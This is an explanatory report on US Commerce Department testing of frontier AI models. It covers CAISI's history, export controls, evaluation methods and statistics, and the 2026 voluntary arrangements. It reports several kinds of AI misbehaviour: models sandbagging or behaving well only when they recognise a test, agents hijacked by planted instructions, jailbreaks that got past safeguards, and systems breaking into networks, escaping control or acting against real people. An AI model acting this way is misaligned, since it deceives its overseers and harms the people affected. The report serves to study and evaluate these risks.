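# Commerce Department oversight of frontier AI developers: testing before release and the government institutes that do it

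## The Commerce Department's AI offices and how they came to test models

The United States Department of Commerce is the cabinet department in charge of export controls, patents, the census, weather forecasting and technical standards. Since 2023 it has also run the federal government's main office for testing frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. That office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Companies that train frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to give it access to models before release. Its staff then test whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon.

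The companies do this voluntarily. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to submit a model for testing, and CAISI cannot require testing or block the release of a model that does badly. Several bills in Congress would change that by letting Commerce or another agency demand information, require tests or audits, or stop a release. One of them, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026), would put Commerce in charge of overseeing frontier developers.

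### One agency that measures and one that forbids

Two parts of Commerce matter here, and they do very different work.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, is a measurement laboratory. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it still maintains the country's reference standards for units such as the second and the kilogram. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's overview of its AI work, lists research, testing, guidelines and standards, and help with applying good practice, but not regulation. (The page was later retitled to follow a presidential order of September 2026.)

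NIST's guidance on AI is voluntary for private companies. Staff publish a draft for comment, then revise and issue it. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft about measuring "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Guidance becomes binding only when someone with legal power requires its use. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, for example, is voluntary for private companies, but a 2017 executive order made federal agencies use it.

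The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has enforcement powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they go abroad. An exporter has to check the item, destination, buyer and intended use against BIS's rules. If a licence is required, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and then approves the application, approves it with conditions, or refuses it. Exporting without a required licence is a violation even if no harm comes of it. The Act sets the civil penalty at up to $300,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar an offender from exporting, and it runs mandatory surveys of American industry.

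For years, BIS's work on AI consisted mainly of restricting sales of advanced chips to China. In June 2026, Commerce applied export controls to models, blocking Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. The article also notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

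Both agencies answer to the same Secretary, but NIST has the technical knowledge and the other agency has the legal power. This separation probably has some advantages, since a developer can show NIST an unreleased model, including its weaknesses, without showing it to an agency that might fine the company for what it finds. Giving NIST's testers the power to punish might make developers somewhat less open, though they could no longer simply decline testing. Much of the argument over the bills is about this tradeoff.

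### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed NIST to write guidelines for testing AI models. It also directed Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to make the developers of the largest models report on their training runs and the results of their own safety tests. The order went further than any earlier federal action, but it did not require companies to submit their models for testing.

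Commerce announced the institute a few days later, at the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit, and placed it inside NIST. Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024. By the end of that year, more than 280 outside organisations belonged to a consortium that advised it, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*.

In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements with developers, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. Each gave it access to the company's major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute was to suggest safety improvements, but the agreements did not oblige the companies to adopt them or give the institute a say over release dates. According to NIST, the institute and its British counterpart conducted a joint test before deployment. The two published evaluations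 of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December.

That counterpart is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government also set up in November 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Like CAISI, it tests frontier models but has no regulatory power over the companies that make them. It is larger than CAISI and is the obvious comparison for it.

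President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty but left the institute in place. In June 2025 Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a break with the past, saying in a statement reprinted by CDO Magazine that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear which standards he meant, since the institute had never imposed any. The trade outlet FedScoop noted at the time that the center kept its core responsibilities, including guidance on the security of AI systems and work with industry. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center further tasks with American developers.

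The emphasis did change. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the center as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It assesses foreign adversaries' AI systems, looking for hidden backdoors among other things. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. That last task is strange for a testing laboratory, and it would be awkward to combine with regulating the same companies at home.

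The long name on that page is the center's third. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on September 29, 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence"; the administration prefers "super intelligence", or SI. By October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The center's page at NIST still has a news item with "CAISI" in its heading, about the center's assessment of a Chinese model. Most of the bills and reporting also use CAISI, so it is the more useful abbreviation to remember.

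### What a test before release is

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before the model is available to outside users. Capabilities are what the model can do. Safeguards are measures that keep it from doing some of those things for people who might misuse them, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its answers. Testers have to look at both because a model can be strong on one and weak on the other.

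A recent chemistry benchmark (a standardised set of test questions) illustrates the difference between testing a model's capability and testing its safeguards. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI developed it with the center under a research agreement that dates from February 2025. Its 600 questions, curated by experts, are ones a chemist might ask for good or bad reasons. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered around 50% of the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it answered in most cases. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not find that pattern.

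CAISI also tests models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Refusals can hide a model's capabilities, which someone could still use by finding a way around the refusals or by stealing a copy of the model and removing them. Only the developer can supply a version of a closed model with weakened or no safeguards, so these tests depend on its cooperation, unlike tests of the public product.

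"Deployment" here means release to outsiders. A developer may use a model internally for weeks or months before then, to write code or do research, and a test timed to the public release comes too late to catch problems that arise during that time. CAISI assesses Chinese models even later, after their release. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. Because anyone can download an open-weight model, CAISI did not need an agreement with Z.ai to test it, but it could not do so before the release.

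### Voluntary test, mandatory test, licence, stop order

News coverage often runs together four arrangements that leave a developer in quite different positions.

In a *voluntary test*, the developer agrees to hand over a model and can decline the next time. It can negotiate which version the testers get and for how long, and it doesn't have to act on a bad result. CAISI's current tests are voluntary, as are AISI's. Developers can still face pressure to agree. Since June 2026, any developer thinking of refusing CAISI has had to consider that another part of the Commerce Department can block its exports.

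Under a *mandatory test*, the law specifies which developers must submit which models and sets a penalty for refusing. The law could require a company to undergo the test and let the government read the results, but still leave the company free to release the model the next day, whatever the outcome. The government gains information and the certainty that the least cooperative developer faces the same test as the most cooperative one. If the law also requires the model to pass before release, the test is effectively a licence.

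Under a *licence to release*, a developer may not release a model until the government approves it. In the United States, a company likewise cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. If the agency is short of staff or slow, the developer has to wait, which could be a serious setback for a frontier model that rivals may overtake within months. The agency also needs a standard for approval, which is hard to write for a technology whose risks are still poorly measured.

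Under a *power to stop a model*, the developer may release it unless the government intervenes, and the government usually needs a reason it can defend in court. American car safety regulation largely works this way. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards and sell them without prior approval, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if it finds a defect. Government delay therefore favours the developer, which matters more for AI than for cars because nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them.

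A stop order does not have to be based on a test. The block on Mythos and Fable is the obvious example, and its partial lifting is, in a way, another. In late June, Lutnick let some companies and agencies have Mythos again after he "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). The decision was the Secretary's to make, and no statute specified what evidence he needed.

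The word "licence" can refer to two different things here. BIS licences are permissions to export. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would license independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess the largest developers. Neither is a licence to release a model, although a demand for an export licence can temporarily have much the same effect as requiring one, as it did for Anthropic.

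### Where matters stand in December 2026

The federal government has voluntary testing of AI models and, through export controls, an improvised power to stop a model. It does not require a test or a licence before release. An executive order of June 2, 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), set a voluntary testing scheme in motion. The order authorises no mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*.

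Testing has remained voluntary since then. On August 3, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the administration had finished the details of its voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their systems had broken into other companies' networks. In September, after further reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. As of November 8, the administration had not said how it would check that the companies were policing themselves, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration has also declined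 to give key documents about the testing framework to a nonprofit that sued for them. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell what the companies have agreed to.

CAISI's position is nearly as insecure as the companies' commitments. The Commerce Department created it without an act of Congress, and its two renamings in under a year and a half suggest how easily an administration can reshape it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish but leave testing voluntary.

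## How a government test of a model is run, and what its result can show

A government test of a model works much the same way whether the developer volunteered for it or a law required it. Staff get access to the model, give it tasks related to some danger, compare its scores with those of people and earlier models, and tell the developer what they found. The US and UK institutes' joint tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024 are still the most useful examples. Both models are long out of date, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but the method has changed less, and the testers were unusually frank about its weaknesses.

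### From access to report

The first step is an agreement on access, such as those the US institute signed in August 2024. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then called themselves, wrote that they had "a limited period of access" before the public did, but they did not give the number of days. The starting date matters because testers who get access early receive an unfinished model, while those who get it late have to hurry and the developer has little time to act on what they find.

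US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported testing an early version of o1 that had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, and that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. They rewrote prompts, added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, and reran the full set of tests. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document for the launch, mentioned that the institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model" but left out their results.

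Testers can measure a model's capabilities without its safeguards. For a comparison in July 2026, CAISI and AISI ran closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. But to learn whether the public product resists misuse, testers need the safeguards in their final form. A thorough test of a closed model therefore requires at least two versions of it.

Next, the testers choose which risks to test. For Claude, the institutes chose biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. For o1, they tested the same areas except the safeguards. They included AI development partly because a model that is bad at hacking might still help someone build one that hacks well. Neither test covered chemical weapons or loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. In biology, the US institute tested practical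 research skills rather than knowledge of weapons, and the UK institute did not publish its findings.

A government can bring in experts whom most private testers cannot. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) reports that experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security lent experts in biology.

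The tasks range from exam questions to long exercises on a computer. For biology, the US institute used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark about practical laboratory work, such as analysing DNA sequences and finding the fault in an experimental procedure. For hacking, both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges. The flag is a string of characters hidden in a computer system, and the model has to get past the system's defences to read it. Scoring is easy, since a submitted flag is either right or wrong.

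The model attempts such a challenge as an agent, meaning that it takes actions as well as answering questions:

1. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far.
2. The model replies with a command it wants to run.
3. The software runs the command in an isolated virtual computer and adds the output to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model submits the flag or uses up its allowance.

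The US institute allowed ten attempts at each of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public benchmark, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had written or commissioned privately. Private tasks are valuable because a model's training data may include public ones and their solutions.

Much of the work goes into elicitation, or drawing out the model's full ability. Before the real test, the institutes ran each model on a separate set of practice tasks, read the logs, and fixed whatever was holding it back. Elicitation can change the conclusion. On questions about DNA sequences, the upgraded Claude did much better with programming tools than without them, and slightly better than human experts. On 33 questions about molecular cloning, o1 scored below the experts when the US institute counted single answers, but matched them when the institute ran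 each question 20 times and took the most common answer.

Testers can also work through a task with the model. Claude had failed one networking challenge in all ten automatic attempts, so a tester from the UK institute tried it with the model. Claude found every device on the network and, once it understood the task, produced a correct plan, but it could not carry out the plan even with help. This result is more informative than a score of zero because it shows that Claude failed at carrying out the plan. A later model might need to improve only at that step.

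A raw score means little without a comparison. LAB-Bench comes with results from human experts with PhD-level training. For Cybench, the institutes knew how long the fastest human team had taken to solve each challenge in the original competition. Neither Claude nor o1 solved any challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes. The UK institute's experts graded its challenges by the skill required, from that of a technical person with little knowledge of security, through that of an "apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience, up to that of a well-resourced state's hackers. The institutes also tested several models already on the market for comparison. If a new model is no better at hacking than one the public has used for months, releasing it probably adds little hacking risk.

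These comparisons are rougher than they look. The testers had tuned their agent software mainly for the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may have put other models at a disadvantage in the November round. They also spent far less on running the models than they would have spent paying a person to do the same work, so a user willing to spend more might get better results.

The institutes gave their initial findings to each developer before release and published a report afterwards. The report on Claude came out four weeks after the model's release, and the one on o1 came out 13 days after. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test, as well as a separate assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The institutes gave no verdict on release, and both reports carry a disclaimer against reading the results as an indication of whether the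 model "is safe or appropriate for release". A government therefore could not simply base a mandatory approval decision on reports like these.

### What the institutes found in 2024

The main scores were as follows. "Best comparison model" means the highest score among the other models in the same round of tests.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Nov. 2024) | Best comparison model | o1 (Dec. 2024) | Best comparison model |
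|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges, solved at least once in ten attempts (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges for a technical non-expert, same measure (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking challenges for an apprentice, same measure (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving AI models, where 0% is no improvement and 100% the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
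| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

(The o1 report's summary of the hacking tests gives the model's apprentice score as 46%, but the results section and NIST's web page both have 36%.)

Neither model was much more dangerous than models already on sale. The institutes judged o1 roughly equal to its predecessors, except that it solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had.

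Many of the gaps in the table are too small to mean much. There were only 13 or 14 apprentice challenges, so solving one more or one fewer moves the score by about seven points. The institutes included Claude in the December round for comparison, and its scores had changed since November although the model was the same. Its apprentice score had risen from 36% to 46%, and its score for improving AI models had fallen from 57% to no more than 49% after the US institute changed how long each attempt could last. If models were not allowed to score above 40% on the apprentice challenges, for example, Claude would have passed in November and failed in December.

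The safeguard results were clearer. In US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), the US institute reported that publicly known techniques got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The UK institute, which also used its own techniques, reported that it routinely got past them. Both noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' systems. They tested one version of the safeguards, and a developer can have further defences, such as monitoring accounts for misuse. Even so, the model's refusals were clearly unreliable at the time.

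The capability scores are now badly out of date. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. In 2026 the institutes' harder tests involve whole simulated networks, and some models complete them.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

Since it was renamed, CAISI has published a series of evaluations of Chinese models. It uses the same basic method for these, but also uses them to measure how far China is behind.

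In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were much larger. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. CAISI also compared the models on censorship, price and downloads. The announcement quoted Secretary Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". That tone is unusual for a measurement laboratory. It does not make the numbers wrong, but a centre that wants developers and foreign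 governments to trust its tests would do better to avoid it.

In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model yet, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. The word "modest" fits the results on one hacking benchmark, Cybench, better than those on the other, CVE-Bench. The two models tied at 40% on Cybench, where OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5%, but Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench and DeepSeek 36.7%. Kimi narrowly beat every American model in the comparison in one mathematics competition.

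Such mixed results make it tempting to boil everything down to a single figure. CAISI (2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The calculation borrows a technique from educational testing called item response theory, in which the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

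p*ᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then compares each model with the trend among leading American models to get a lag in months. On its scale, where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds on any given task.

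DeepSeek's own results had put V4 only about two months behind, compared with CAISI's eight. Each figure could be accurate for the benchmarks it was based on. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, and in the mathematics competitions nearly every model scored over 90%, so those tests could hardly distinguish between them. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI had built and kept private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not choose them by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. These precautions make CAISI's estimate more believable than DeepSeek's.

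Still, the number of months a model lags behind the frontier doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A model eight months behind can do roughly what the best models could do eight months ago. If those models could already help with a serious attack, the lag gives little reassurance, particularly for an open-weight model.

The July 2026 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 dealt with danger more directly. Moonshot released the model as a service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the release, on July 23. In one test, the model was given descriptions of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and had to turn them into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target,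 while the strongest models in the comparison reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

In the other test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying in either test.

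### What follows from a success, and from a failure

Kimi K3's one complete run matters more than its nine incomplete ones because it proved that the model can carry out a long attack without human help, at least on a small, weakly defended network that the attacker has already entered. The other nine runs show only that the model does not succeed every time.

A success needs checking because the model might have memorised the answer to a public task, or eliminated the wrong options in a multiple-choice question without knowing the right one. To check this for o1, the US institute rewrote some multiple-choice DNA questions as open-ended ones. Scores generally fell, though some of the answers marked wrong were off by one, such as 380 for 379. Test conditions also differ from real ones. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders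 had included a path for the attacker to find. Completing it is therefore strong evidence that a model can attack similar networks, but weaker evidence that it can attack a bank's.

A failure is harder to interpret, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose testers give a model the same task *n* times and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each independent attempt is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To find the largest *p* that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

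(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. With 100 failures in 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. With ten failures in ten attempts, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

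Someone with a 3% chance of success on each attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The chance of at least one success matters more for hacking, since an attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in worked and can easily try again. In biology, each failed attempt might take weeks in a laboratory, so the chance of success on a single attempt matters more.

In the December 2024 round, for example, o1 failed one of the easier UK challenges in all ten attempts, while two versions of Claude each solved it once in ten. This is weak evidence that o1 is worse at the challenge, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

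In November, US AISI and UK AISI listed four challenges that the upgraded Claude could solve and the older Claude could not. In December, they reported that the older Claude had solved three of the four. The model had not changed, so either it was luckier the second time or the testers' software had improved. In both cases, the earlier failures were a poor guide to its ability.

Kimi K3's record of 0 out of 41 on the most serious browser attacks gives an upper bound of about 7% on its average success rate against similar vulnerabilities under the same conditions. It could do much better on an unusually easy one. It succeeded in one of ten attempts on the simulated network, so its true success rate there could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. More attempts would narrow the range, but long tests are expensive because Kimi K3 could use up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text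 that a model reads and writes) in each attempt. UK AISI has released a tool that continues a test where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they have settled, which should at least direct spending to where more attempts are useful.

In a test of safeguards, the testers act as attackers. If they succeed, they have proved a weakness. If they fail repeatedly, the result puts the same sort of bound on how often an attack succeeds as a capability test puts on capabilities. The bound for safeguards is probably less reliable, because attackers invent new techniques and the testers' past attempts are not a random sample of future attacks.

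### Short windows, later changes and models that recognise a test

This arithmetic assumes that only chance varies. In practice, conditions also change, and extra attempts under the old conditions do not account for that.

Testers have only days or weeks with a model, much less time than its users will have. The UK institute wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities in the time available. It had tried only one agent design and had not adapted it to particular tasks. Limiting the number of messages a model can use sometimes makes little difference, as when cutting Claude's allowance on the Cybench challenges from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point. But o1 kept solving new challenges with more messages after the other models had levelled off, so a limit that was high enough for the older models may have hidden some of o1's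 ability. The institutes expected users to discover techniques that the testers had missed, and planned to test further after release.

The model also changes after it is tested. The o1 that the institutes tested had trouble using tools, and they warned that a version better at using them might do better on many of the tests. The tested version also lacked some safeguards that the public version would have. The public o1 may therefore have been both more capable and better protected, but the published results don't show by how much. Because developers keep updating their models after release and users connect them to new tools, a result is best read as describing one version of a model, with the tools it had when it was tested.

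If a model behaves well because it has noticed that it is being tested, its good behaviour is no evidence about what it will do elsewhere. A model might also hide its abilities by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. The rule of three fails here, because even three thousand clean runs give no assurance if the model recognised the test in all of them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of the danger from its own models, lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often, and be better at acting covertly, than the company believes. Testers can respond by making tests more lifelike, reading the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, and comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. That comparison requires records that only the developer has. More lifelike tests need careful containment, as AISI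 learned when agents in a routine hacking test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### How far testing can rule out misalignment

The problem is worst for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. A hacking test can check whether the model found a flag, a hidden piece of text that proves it broke in, but misalignment might appear only in rare circumstances or when the model infers that it is not being observed.

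In its August report, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely. The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and another model, which the company calls Model 2, as they stood in mid-July 2026. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely. It adds that its monitoring and security would probably catch many of the dangerous cases. In the worst case, where severe misalignment is present everywhere and nobody has noticed it, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that a catastrophe would be prevented.

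In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training methods. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

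The review has its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, without testing the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the researchers did not change their conclusions at its request. The review's criticisms seem fairly credible, since Anthropic allowed their publication.

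The review's reasoning matters for any government scheme. CAISI and AISI are well placed to check the claim that a model is too weak to do it, because they are best at measuring capabilities. But that claim stops being true as models improve. By the time the review came out, three months after the date Anthropic's report covers, the company had released newer models. Once a model is capable enough, the case for safety has to rest on how the company trained it and whether the monitoring works. Testers can learn little about either by prompting the finished model, so they need the company's records and its staff's cooperation.

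METR has since had more of that kind of access. Anthropic gave it extensive internal data to study a related question, whether AI might dangerously speed up AI research. In an earlier review of the company's February report, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

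Outsiders have trouble checking that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. A government office with legal powers could probably see at least as much as METR did, but it would have the same difficulty publishing the evidence, so the public would have to take a good deal on trust.

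## The voluntary testing arrangements of 2026

Voluntary testing takes place under two overlapping arrangements. CAISI has agreements with five American developers, and in August 2026 the White House completed a separate framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release. The administration has not published the full terms of either.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the developer of the Grok models. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in August 2024. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from Secretary Lutnick and the AI Action Plan. NIST did not explain what had changed.

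Like the 2024 agreements, the new ones cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. OpenAI also gave the government early access to GPT-5.5 for national security testing, an executive said (Rozen, 2026).

The figure of 40 is hard to interpret. NIST did not list the models or say how many of the tests took place before release, and CAISI has published reports on only a few. A quick check of one model and a long study of another might each count as one.

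The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Testers need classified information to write some questions or grade the answers, for example to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon is correct, and they cannot put that information on an ordinary computer. CAISI's own evaluations are mostly unclassified, so it depends on other agencies for this work. It convenes a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Evaluators from across government can join a test and regularly give feedback through the task force. The US institute similarly borrowed experts for its test of o1 in 2024, but a standing group should be quicker to assemble when a developer offers a model at short notice.

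NIST said the intended results were shared information, "voluntary product improvements" and a better understanding of AI in government. It mentioned no consequences for a developer whose model does badly.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is narrower than CAISI's agreements because its testing provisions concern only hacking. In April, Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. Trump then postponed signing an earlier draft of the order, which would have asked developers for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The final order reduced the maximum to 30 days.

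The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the term "covered frontier model" without giving a public definition. Section 3 sets out a process for deciding which models qualify:

1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmarking process for hacking ability and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building reaches the threshold. The director of the NSA decides.
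3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", which are outside organisations that get it early.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

Under the order, the 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as running up to the public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

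The order divides the work as follows.

| Body | Part in testing under the order |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Joint lead on the benchmarks and the framework |
| NSA, for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) | Joint lead; its director decides which models are covered |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), for Homeland Security | Joint lead; the NSA consults its director on which models are covered |
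| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Consulted on the design and on which models are covered |
| Commerce, through the director of NIST | Consulted on the design |

Treasury's lead role in AI testing is less surprising given that the order also puts it in charge of forming a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

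The order gives Commerce a small part, even though the department houses CAISI, the office with the testing agreements. It does not mention CAISI, and it does not require the NSA to consult Commerce about whether a model is covered. In practice CAISI has done more than the order suggests, as the case of GPT-5.6 shows below. Still, judging by the order, the president probably did not want Commerce to be the main overseer of frontier AI.

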